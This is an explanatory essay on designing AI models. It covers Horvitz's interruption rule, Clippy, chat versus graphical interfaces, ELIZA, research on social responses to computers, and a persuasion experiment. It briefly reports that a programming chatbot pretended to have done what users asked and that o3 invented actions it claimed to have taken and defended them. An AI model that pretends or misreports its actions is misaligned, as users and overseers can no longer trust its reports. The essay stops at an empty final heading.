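The calculation depends on an accurate probability. If the photo assistant estimates 70% in cases where users want the deletion only half the time, its estimate will exceed the 0.625 threshold and it will delete the photos, at an average loss of 0.2 each time.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), co-written by Horvitz, shows that good probabilities are still hard to get. It presents Gumbo, an assistant that infers facts about its user from screenshots and applies Horvitz's rule to decide which suggestions to show. In a test of the underlying model, 18 people gave it access to 200 of their emails and then judged its statements about them, such as that someone was probably a frequent traveller. They accepted 76% of the statements. The model's confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.17. This score is the average squared gap between the stated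 probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect. The paper calls the model well calibrated, and most of the errors came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. But a program that assigned every statement a 76% probability would have scored about 0.18, which is almost as good. An assistant would also need much more than accurate statements about someone's travels to determine whether they want help right now.

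The rule also requires values for a and b. Gumbo gets them from a language model, so a single misunderstanding of the user can distort the probability, the benefit and the cost together. The rule also treats every action as independent. Gumbo's developers found that, although each suggestion that passed the test was worth showing by itself, too many passed, so they limited suggestions to one a minute.

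Treating reversible mistakes as minor assumes that the user notices them. The bin doesn't help someone who never checks it before the assistant empties it. The rule also counts the benefit of the assistant's action but not the practice the user misses. Each time, this loss may be too small to matter, but a user who has delegated the same task 200 times may no longer be able to judge whether the assistant did it well. A designer could raise the threshold by adding this loss to a and subtracting it from b, but would have to know how large it is.

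### Microsoft's Office Assistant

Horvitz had worked on these questions since 1993 in a Microsoft project called Lumière, which tried to infer what users of office software needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which people worked in the spreadsheet program Excel while human experts in another room followed their screens and typed advice. The participants believed that an experimental help system was watching them.

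Even the experts were usually unsure what a user was trying to do. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. This also complicates Horvitz's rule, because a system that learns from its users' behaviour may be learning from behaviour it caused. With experience, the experts gave less advice, in smaller steps, and began it with "if you are trying to...".

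The prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems. It calculated the probability that the user wanted help, based on signs of trouble such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, or pausing after a burst of activity. It opened a small window only when this probability passed a threshold the user had set. Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, describes a "volume control" in the window that let users ask the system to bother them more or less. The window didn't interrupt typing, and it disappeared with a short apology if the user ignored it. The prototype also kept a record of what each user could already do.

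In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy*, Steven Sinofsky, then a manager on Microsoft's Office team, recalls that customers wrote in to request features the programs already had. In most workplaces, people depended on one colleague who had mastered the software, and the team wanted Office itself to provide that kind of help. Microsoft released the Office Assistant with Office 97. It was an animated character, by default a paper clip that users called Clippy.

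The Assistant left out most of what made Lumière cautious. It covered thousands of possible goals, but it used only a few recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. It applied Lumière's kind of probabilistic reasoning only when a user asked for help. Simpler, fixed rules determined when the character would volunteer a tip, and Horvitz writes that the researchers had feared this approach would distract people.

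The most notorious rule applied when someone typed "Dear", a name and a return. The Assistant displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offering to help. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake", and says users who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused. The guess about the letter was nearly always right, but Horvitz's p is the probability that the user wants the help. If one letter-writer in ten wanted it, p would be 0.1, well below even the threshold of 0.33 for a harmless action. LookOut avoided this confusion by estimating whether the user would want to schedule something, not just whether the email mentioned a meeting.

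The character itself seems to have made things worse. Luke Swartz's thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, found that people's reactions to such an agent depended on what they called it, how it looked, and whether it followed social etiquette. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work had inspired the Assistant and who advised the Office team, called Clippy "utterly clueless and oblivious to the appropriate ways to treat people" (quoted in BBC Science Focus, *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*).

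This had not shown up in early tests. Sinofsky remembers much praise from ordinary users, though many technical users wanted to turn the Assistant off immediately. A short test may not have shown how people would feel after repeated interruptions. Microsoft disabled the Assistant by default in 2001, according to Fortune (2016), and it was gone from Office by 2008, according to Business Insider's *Why Microsoft Office's Clippy had to die*.

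Clippy's makers still disagree about why it failed. Sinofsky reports that Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher behind the probabilistic methods, told *The Economist* that Office hadn't used enough of the technology. Sinofsky replies that the technology of the time couldn't handle the number of commands in Office. The Lumière paper supports Horvitz's account of what was missing. But since even human experts had struggled to guess users' goals, Sinofsky may be right that a more faithful version would have failed too. Clippy's failure is good evidence against interrupting people based on crude rules, but much weaker evidence about Horvitz's method, which Microsoft didn't use for the interruptions.

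### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Maes's position has gained ground as agents have become much more capable. In an article on trends for 2026, the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, describes users who state a goal and let an agent plan and carry out the work. It expects the graphical interface to become a fallback.

*Software as Content* (2026) revives Shneiderman's argument against the chat window. It argues that the graphical interface "made the action space visible" and that chat brings back the command line at a higher level of abstraction. It proposes that an agent should answer in text when a sentence is enough, and otherwise build a small application for the task. The agent still does much of the work, but the user can inspect and adjust that work by directly manipulating objects in the application.

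The designer and researcher Geoffrey Litt makes a similar case in an imaginary dialogue, *Is chat a good UI for AI?* (2025). A wizard offers his pupil either a compass or "Mr. Magnetic", a fairy who will say which way the pupil is facing. The pupil takes the compass because he can read it at a glance and doesn't want a conversation every time. Litt grants that chat is better for open-ended questions. For repeated tasks, he wants graphical programs that users can customize with the help of AI. Like Norman's objections to gestures, these are arguments from examples. The pupil also learned to use a compass in the Boy Scouts, and many users don't have that kind of experience with their tools.

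In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try typical tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities didn't match participants' expectations, and the agents were poor at monitoring themselves, which collaboration requires. Agents have improved since, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier for users to know what to expect.

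*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of alerts in urgent tasks, still cites Horvitz's idea of weighing an interruption's benefit against the disruption it causes. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) similarly describes how badly timed help can disrupt what users are doing, while a system that defers to them too much can delay the work. Gumbo shows one practical compromise. It may search for a place to rent a suit without being asked, but it leaves the order to the user because an order is hard to undo.

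Maes had argued that people with too much to do must delegate. The Swedish research institute RISE suggests in *The Control Room for Agentic AI* that delegating to several agents can leave a person short of the understanding needed to steer and judge their work. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco (2026) treats trustworthiness as something designers must build separately from autonomy, with features that let users see and control what an agent does. In 1997, Shneiderman had similarly urged the builders of agents to show users what was happening so that they could supervise it.

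## What can users work out about a system they can only talk to?

People can supervise an assistant only if they have some idea of what it can do and what it has just done. A graphical interface shows much of this on the screen, but someone who can only talk to a system has to infer it from the replies. Psychologists call the result a mental model, a working picture of how something behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do next.

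### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps that every user has to cross. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the user wants and the actions the system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between the system's state and the user's understanding of it. An interface feels less direct the more thought it takes to cross these gaps.

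One example of a gulf of evaluation is an operator who wants to control how fast a water tank fills. If the meter shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it, remember earlier readings and work out the rate. Displaying the rate itself saves this effort. Practice can make a gulf harder to notice without closing it. An expert in the text editor vi said that he only had to think "delete that word" and his fingers typed "dw". This felt direct to him, but a newcomer would still have to learn the command.

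Suppose the treasurer of a sports club keeps a spreadsheet with one row per month and wants to know average monthly spending. To calculate it in the spreadsheet, she has to know that a function for averages exists, find its name and select the right cells. If she can ask an assistant "What did we spend per month on average?", she needs none of this, and the gulf of execution nearly disappears.

Suppose the sheet has figures for ten months, adding up to £6,000, and two empty cells. The usual averaging function skips empty cells, so it gives £600. If the club was closed for those two months and spent nothing, the right answer is £500. If the treasurer hasn't entered the bills yet, £600 is the better estimate. On the sheet, the gaps are in the same column as the result, so she has a fair chance of noticing them. In the chat, she reads that average spending was £600 a month, which looks complete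 in either case, so she may not realise there is anything to ask about.

The spreadsheet also updates the average as soon as she enters a missing bill. Hutchins and colleagues thought this continual display was part of what made spreadsheets so valuable. But the answer in the chat stays at £600 until she asks again. As Hutchins and colleagues pointed out, people in a conversation can refer to what was said earlier but cannot operate on it.

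Language can also narrow the gulf of evaluation. The tank operator could ask how fast the water is rising and get an answer in those terms. A treasurer who finds spreadsheets hard to read might learn more from "£600, leaving out July and August, which are empty" than from the sheet. But a reply that makes the figures easier to understand can also hide them, and the treasurer may not notice the empty months unless the reply mentions them.

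Hutchins and colleagues also thought there was "great power in descriptions", and that direct manipulation handled repetitive jobs and whole classes of objects badly. The treasurer can ask in one sentence for every month in which the club spent more than it did a year earlier, while marking those months by hand would take many clicks. But in 1985, bringing a command language closer to the way users thought about one kind of task usually made other tasks harder or impossible to express. Language models have largely removed that trade-off, which is why the gulf of execution has narrowed for so many tasks at once.

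### The gulf of envisioning

The treasurer at least knew what she wanted. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that interface designers could usually assume this of their users. In Norman's standard account of using a machine, a person sets a goal, forms an intention, chooses and carries out an action, and then perceives, interprets and judges the result. Designers concentrated on the later stages, since someone who clicks "Bold" presumably wants bold text. With a language model, forming the intention becomes most of the user's work.

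One example is a request for a toast at a friend's retirement party. "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something generic. In a better request, the user explains that Taylor is their best friend and asks for a toast of about five minutes that includes a joke and wishes Taylor well on the golf course. But to write this request, the user has to plan a good part of the toast.

Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between a first idea and a request to the model the gulf of envisioning, and divide it into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to set up a task so that the model can do it. Shortening a two-page text to one page involves dozens of choices about what to keep. A person doing the work often discovers these choices along the way, but someone who delegates it has to anticipate them. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, since small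 changes in wording can change the output considerably.

The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the result. People who write a toast themselves find out what they want by trying ideas and rejecting some. If they state only the goal, they start by judging a finished text, with little to compare it with. They may keep polishing the first draft when a quite different toast would have been better, or accept it because they can't say what is missing. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest this can lead to overreliance.

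They based their argument on cognitive science and an analysis of existing tools, and did not test it in an experiment. The three gaps probably respond differently to better models. A capable assistant can handle loose wording and ask who the audience is, which narrows the instruction gap. It does much less for the intentionality gap, because a more polished draft is harder to fault. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge, and proposes narrowing it both with interfaces that make models easier to guide and with models that understand their users better.

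### What people learn from a menu

Discoverability is designers' term for how easily people can find out what a system does by using it. For example, a treasurer who opens a spreadsheet's list of functions to look for the average will also see the median, and may realise that it suits her better because one huge repair bill distorts the average. If a command is grey, she learns that it exists but doesn't apply at the moment. The menu is also finite, so she can stop looking once she has seen that it contains nothing for mailing the accounts to members.

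An empty text box looks the same whatever system is behind it. Many assistants display a few sample requests, but Subramonyam and colleagues found that the ones in ChatGPT were too general to help people plan a particular task. The essay *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022) contrasts prompts with files. A file's icon shows its type and perhaps a preview, and the user can drag it into the bin and out again. A prompt gives only coarse control over a "black box", and users can't turn it up slightly to see what happens.

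Users of the voice assistants of the 2010s had to find out what the systems could do by asking. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users, ten of whom used Siri. Half of the 14 said outright that they didn't know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, while others assumed it could do very little. Most were also unsure whether it learned from them, so they couldn't tell whether repeating a failed request would ever help. After an assistant had failed at an important task about two to six times, most people settled on an opinion of it and used it only for simple jobs such as reminders.

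Jokes made the misunderstanding worse. All but one of the participants had started by playing with their assistant, often triggering funny replies that its makers had built in. A system that jokes seems to understand a great deal, and people with little technical knowledge came to expect more than it could deliver. One woman whose assistant kept misunderstanding her requests was surprised because "she nailed the jokes though". Users of Google Now, which had less personality, saw it as a way to search by voice and had more accurate expectations. When something went wrong, technically skilled participants tended to blame the technology, while the others tended to blame themselves.

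In Luger and Sellen's interviews, all the participants wanted to see complex tasks on a screen before trusting that the assistant had done them properly. They accepted spoken confirmation alone for setting an ordinary alarm, but not for sending an important email. The interviews took place between November 2014 and February 2015, mostly with British men, and the assistants have changed enormously since. They are useful mainly as a record of how people reason about a system that shows them almost nothing.

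Language models solved most of the problems with phrasing, but people still misjudge what assistants can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations. In 450 of the conversations, about 4%, the user's request relied on an ability the chatbot lacked. For instance, some people pasted in a link and told the chatbot to use the data there.

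The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others it answered with qualifications or pretended to have done what the user asked. Pretending confirms the user's mistaken assumption, which a refusal would have corrected. Among the most common of these assumptions, the chatbot refused least often where pretending was easiest.

The 4% is a rough figure, because some of these users may have been testing the chatbot and O'Brien and colleagues counted only eight clear-cut kinds of misconception. Many of the same requests are now reasonable because many assistants can search the web and run code. But products whose text boxes look alike still differ in what they can do.

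### A dashboard and a chatbot in the same factory

Unlike this research, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversation with a graphical interface for the same tasks, using data from an invented factory. The graphical interface was a commercial dashboard of charts and tables. The conversational one was a chatbot that the researchers built on the language model GPT-4o and that people used through the messaging app Telegram. It could search, filter, compare and add up the same data.

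The first two of the four tasks were to look up the day in February when the factory used the most energy and how long a particular welding machine stood idle in the first week of March. The third was to decide which cutting machine would benefit most from switching off automatically, which meant combining idle time, power use and cost. The fourth was to choose a cutting, an assembly and a testing machine for an urgent order.

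Each of the 20 participants did one look-up and one of the harder tasks with each interface, so ten people did each task on the dashboard and ten on the chatbot. After every task, they rated their mental workload using NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The researchers marked the look-ups as right or wrong and scored the harder tasks by how close the choice came to the best one. The table gives the chatbot's results relative to the dashboard's, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

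| Task | Workload (100-point scale) | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Day with the highest energy use | 9 points lower* | 41% shorter* | the same |
| 2. Idle time of one machine | 8 points lower | 8% longer | 40 points higher |
| 3. Machine to switch off automatically | 22 points lower | 46% shorter* | about 25 points higher* |
| 4. Machines for an urgent order | slightly lower | 30% longer | about 12 points higher |

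The chatbot looks somewhat better on these figures, but the evidence is thin. With ten people in each group, the 40-point gap in task 2 is a difference of four correct answers, which could easily be chance. All four significant differences come from tasks 1 and 3, which the same ten people did with the chatbot. If these ten were simply quicker than the others, they would also have been quicker with the dashboard in tasks 2 and 4, and they were. Averaging across all four tasks cancels out any such difference between the groups and leaves the chatbot about 18% faster. The results for workload and accuracy are more consistent, since the chatbot never did worse on either.

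In the interviews, participants said that the chatbot took fewer steps than the dashboard. With the dashboard, they had to find the right view, remember the numbers, switch to another view and compare. One person zoomed in on a machine and couldn't find the way back. They could instead ask the chatbot a single question, provided they could word it clearly. The chatbot could also explain industrial terms that some of them didn't know.

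The dashboard let participants inspect the values, and several said they were more confident when they could see the raw data behind an answer. Some who doubted the chatbot asked it the same question again to see whether the answer changed, which used up part of the time they had saved. Others suggested using the dashboard for an overview when they didn't yet know what to ask, and the chatbot once they had a definite question.

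Their stated preferences followed the same division. Twelve people rated the chatbot as more useful, two the dashboard, and six rated them equally. For speed, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. When they needed high confidence in the information, 18 would choose the dashboard, two said both equally, and nobody chose the chatbot alone. If those 18 had chosen at random, they would all have picked the dashboard only about once in 260,000 times, so the evidence for this preference is much stronger than for any of the differences in performance.

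Participants were only saying what they would do, though, and they sometimes used the chatbot's answers while doubting them. The experiment had no planned errors, so it can't show whether people would have caught a wrong answer more often on the dashboard. When participants lacked confidence in the dashboard, they often blamed their own inexperience, but when they doubted the chatbot, they were more likely to blame the chatbot. Luger and Sellen's less technical participants had blamed themselves for an assistant's failures. The difference may be due to who took part, since 18 of the 20 people in the factory experiment had a background in computer science.

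Figliè and colleagues call their study exploratory. The participants were mostly students, new to the dashboard and to factories. A manager who uses a dashboard every day would probably find it much less tiring. The tasks were short, and everyone did the look-ups first. One author holds a senior position at the company that makes the dashboard, and the company also paid for access to GPT-4o. The results also conflict with a 2022 experiment by Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres, in which a chatbot caused more mental effort than menus did. Figliè and colleagues suggest that the older chatbot's technology may be the reason.

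### Is language only another layer?

Talking to a system may spare users less than it seems if they still have to know what is in the factory's data before they can ask a good question. The software company Explosion made this argument in an essay about assistants like Siri, writing that a linguistic interface "is just an interface". Its example is an imaginary program that can show the weather, show the calendar, call the user's mother or tell a joke. A graphical version works out which of four buttons the user clicked, while a linguistic version works out which of the four functions the user's words refer to. Even if the program understood language perfectly, users would get no further than they would with a click, and they would still have to know that the four functions exist.

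A conversation can follow a menu that the user can't see. For example, an assistant might ask whether a customer wants car insurance and then whether they already have a policy, with each answer leading to a different branch. One writer was happy to use words to find a nearby café that was open after ten and had Wi-Fi and vegetarian food, but preferred a web form for booking a flight to Australia.

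The essay made one exception, for systems that turn the user's instructions into program code and run it, and advised against building them. Many assistants now work this way. Given the treasurer's spreadsheet, an assistant can write a calculation that no menu offers, so the comparison with four buttons no longer holds. The point about structure still applies, because someone has to know what the sheet records, whether the request is a formula or a sentence. If it records when the club paid its bills, a question about what the club spent in March will get an answer about payments made that month, including those for things it bought in February.

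But the treasurer can ask the assistant about the dates, and it can read the column headings and tell her they are payment dates, which no menu does. A good explanation can teach users the structure of an application when they need it, and they can check the explanation against the sheet. This is the best reply to Explosion's argument. It works for questions about the application, but less well when users ask the assistant about itself.

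Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved with each successive model.

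In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine tasks in a row, paying a dollar for each success and deducting a dollar for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. After seeing their own failures, some models turned down more tasks and earned more, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

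Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the first two experiments, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances of success. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. Current assistants may judge their own abilities more accurately, but among the models tested, the more capable ones were not reliably better at this.

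Other research finds that models have some self-knowledge, but it is patchy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the others had been trained on records of that behaviour. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which models understood their purpose well, but knowledge of their own functional limits was the weakest of the four kinds of awareness measured. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the mechanism in a model that registers whether a name is familiar seems to work separately from those that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore recognise a name, say that it knows the person and still get the facts wrong.

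SHRDLU could look up the reasons for its moves, but a language model that describes its own abilities or actions may just be producing more plausible text. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report that found OpenAI's model o3 often invented actions it claimed to have taken and defended the inventions when users challenged them. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that assistants should also show people, outside the conversation, what they can do. For example, a list of the tools that are switched on would let users check the assistant's account of itself.

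## Why do people respond socially to machines that use language?

Users can learn what an assistant can do from a list of its tools, but they also judge it by the way it talks. Users judged ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist, this way in the 1960s, even though its largest script reacted to only about 50 words.

### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT, where people typed to it through a time-sharing system. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's rules in detail because he wanted readers to stop finding it impressive. ELIZA searches the user's sentence for a keyword. Each keyword has a list of templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has a list of replies that reuse some of those parts.

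Suppose a user types "You are very helpful." ELIZA replaces "you" with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". "You" is also a keyword, so ELIZA tries that keyword's templates in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", so it doesn't fit. The second fits because it requires only "I are", with any words before and after. ELIZA inserts the words after "I are" into the template's first reply and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the template fits, ELIZA uses the next reply in the list, so it takes a while to repeat itself.

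ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and ELIZA responds to "everybody" because Weizenbaum thought that people who say it usually have someone specific in mind. It prints a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. If a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA prints something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come to talk to ELIZA. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. ELIZA produced this question, which reads like an insight, by storing an earlier sentence containing "my" and using it when nothing else fitted.

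Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they read intelligence into its replies. Weizenbaum reported that some were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users wanted to be alone with it. Weizenbaum gave no numbers, so it is unclear how common such reactions were.

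Weizenbaum saw a danger in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, since people might then also trust its judgement. ELIZA worked because its replies hid its lack of understanding. He thought a useful successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the user could correct them.

### Were people polite to computers?

ELIZA seemed somewhat human because it appeared to converse. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, the Stanford researcher who later criticised Clippy, and his colleague Byron Reeves tested whether people would also apply social rules to machines that hardly seemed human. Their research programme became known as "computers are social actors".

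Its best-known experiment, first published in 1994, tested whether people give a computer a kinder answer when it asks about itself, as they usually do for a person. A teacher who asks "How was my lesson?", for example, usually gets a kinder answer than a colleague who asks about the same lesson.

Thirty Stanford students each took a lesson from a computer. It showed them 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question test. It told every student that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the sessions on 21 items, such as friendliness, competence and fairness. Ten students gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper.

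Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on the study's index, while those who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. *Are people polite to computers?* reports the same pattern in two experiments with 30 people each, one using a computer that communicated in text and the other a computer that spoke. In the text version, the computer had no name, face or voice and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

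Reeves and Nass explained such results through evolution, arguing that for most of human history only living creatures, mainly other people, behaved socially, so the brain developed quick reactions to social behaviour and no separate reaction for machines. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called these reactions "mindless" and argued that a belief that computers are like people couldn't explain them, since participants typically denied that computers deserved social treatment. If the reactions are automatic, experience with computers should make little difference, and Nass and Reeves (1997), in *Social and Natural Interfaces*, wrote that "all people" expect computers to obey social rules.

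*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whichever computer people used to give it, and the ratings varied about equally in both groups.

Heyselaar's main explanation is that computers are no longer new. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. Heyselaar notes that later studies found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 but not to robots in 2021. The pattern is loose, though. One study that found no effect tested a text chatbot from 2003, which was probably less familiar to its users than desktop computers were to Nass's students.

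Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume all computers are connected. Participants who thought the first computer would receive what they typed into the second may have been polite to both. The ratings fit this idea, since both averages were close to the polite 5.6 of the original experiment and well above 4.5. But Dutch participants in 2022 may simply have liked the lesson more than Californians did in the 1990s.

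Alternatively, the original effect may have been smaller than it appeared. The study had ten people per group, and its published statistics imply a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a subtle social influence. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Heyselaar's study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

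The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that everyone is automatically polite to any computer. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which Heyselaar didn't test. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. But people can respond socially to a machine and still treat it differently from a human being. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. *Social Computing* cites a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz in which people did more to build a relationship when they believed they were typing to a person rather than a program.

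### Four reasons to believe a machine that talks

Believing a computer too readily can do much more harm than being polite to it. Researchers have proposed several ways that conversing with a computer could lead people to believe what it says.

Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, is the concept closest to Nass's theory. If a machine's name or friendly tone makes users feel that somebody is there, they may hesitate to doubt or contradict the machine, as they would with a person.

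More generally, as the philosopher Paul Grice described, people in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating, which means saying what they believe and have evidence for, keeping to the point and giving as much information as the listener needs. ELIZA's users relied on this assumption when they found a purpose in its questions. The assumption also leads listeners to draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. The treasurer may take her £600 average as complete because a helpful person would have mentioned the two empty months.

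Users may also believe a machine because it seems more objective than a person, since a program has no moods and no friends to favour. Finally, they may believe it because it writes fluently, and text that is easy to read tends to feel true.

These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can help to separate them:

| | If the assistant becomes warmer | If the same words move from a chat to a plain page |
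|---|---|---|
| Social presence | people believe it more | people believe it less |
| Assumed cooperation | little change | people believe it somewhat less, because nobody is answering their question |
| Belief in objectivity | people believe it less | little change if they know a machine wrote it |
| Fluency | no change unless the text becomes easier to read | no change |

Several mechanisms may operate at once, and behaviour that looks social can have another cause. *Who Accommodates Whom?* discusses research in which people copied a computer's sentence structures more than another person's. The researchers concluded that people saw the computer as a partner with limited abilities and tried to make things easy for it. If so, people should copy a fluent language model less. But if they copy it as much as they copied the computer, they may be reacting to it as a kind of social partner, whatever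 they think of its abilities.

### The cues a developer can choose

Early experiments suggested that a few cues are enough for people to respond to a machine as if it were a person. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues used minimal cues to give a computer a dominant or submissive personality, and 48 participants responded to it much as they would to a person with that personality. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), people treated different computer voices as different individuals. They also considered a computer's praise of another computer more valid than its praise of itself, just as they discount people who boast.

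Most assistants now use "I", and many have a name and a voice. How a chatbot is introduced may also matter. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, even though they knew it wasn't. But the experiment had only 22 participants and short conversations, and people can tell a chatbot more about themselves without believing what it tells them.

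Some chat windows show moving dots before a reply, as if someone were typing. Users can tell from the dots that an answer is coming, but not whether it will be right. If the dots made people more likely to believe the answer, social presence would be a likely reason, since the dots don't change the text.

Tone affects how people judge the speaker's character. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, participants read feedback from either a chatbot or a human teacher, worded politely or directly. They rated the polite version as more benevolent and the direct one higher on agency, a measure of how capable and assertive someone seems. They still rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review, lists early findings that users preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer that belonged to their own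 colour-coded team.

Letting users ask questions can also make advice more influential. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and others could request one. People gave the advice more weight when they saw an explanation or could request one. They gave it less weight when the explanation hinted that the advice might be poor. This fits Grice's account, in which listeners adjust to signs that a speaker lacks evidence, and suggests that people still pay attention to what a chatbot says.

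Memory is the newest of these cues to become widespread, although ELIZA's remark about the boyfriend shows that even a little memory can be effective. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Today's assistants can remember a user's job, interests and past conversations and adapt their answers, so results from the 1990s may not carry over to them.

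### Arguing against the experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth together with knowledge of the user. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city that wants to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They did both again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4.

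The researchers had told the assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone but never openly disagreed with the experts or told people what to decide. In the warm version, it praised the user's questions and added emojis. In the "contextualized" version, it explained the arguments with comparisons from the user's work, studies or hobbies. Each of the four groups (neutral, warm, contextualized, and both) had about 100 participants.

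The neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only contextualization reduced this effect by about seven points. The assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a user's hobbies suit a warm speaker but seem out of place from a neutral one, though they didn't test this.

The decisions hardly differed between the groups. In every group, 38% to 44% of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, which was 54% to 60% of those who had approved it at first. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it at first switched to approving it. So warmth and contextualization changed how people felt about the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

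Participants also answered questions about emotional trust, which is feeling comfortable with the assistant, and competence trust, which is believing that it is capable. Only competence trust predicted whether people followed the assistant's argument. But participants answered these questions after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it. Agreeable people were less likely to follow the argument. People who said they knew a lot about AI were more likely to follow it, even though they were less inclined to think the assistant competent. They may have been overconfident in their ability to judge its arguments.

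These results count against a simple version of social presence, in which a warmer machine is more convincing. Fluency doesn't explain them well either, because warmth and contextualization both made the answers easier to read. Assumed cooperation and a belief in objectivity fit the results better. But participants didn't find the neutral assistant cold, rating its warmth 4.49 on a seven-point scale. Contextualization also made the answers about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments.

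Yazan and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The assistant's answers always came last and ended by encouraging people to reconsider the budget, and the experts had no chance to reply. No group read the same arguments in a leaflet or heard them from a person, so the arguments themselves may have caused most of the changes of mind. The scenario also had no right answer, so the changes of mind are evidence of reliance but not of overreliance.

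### When warmth changes the answer

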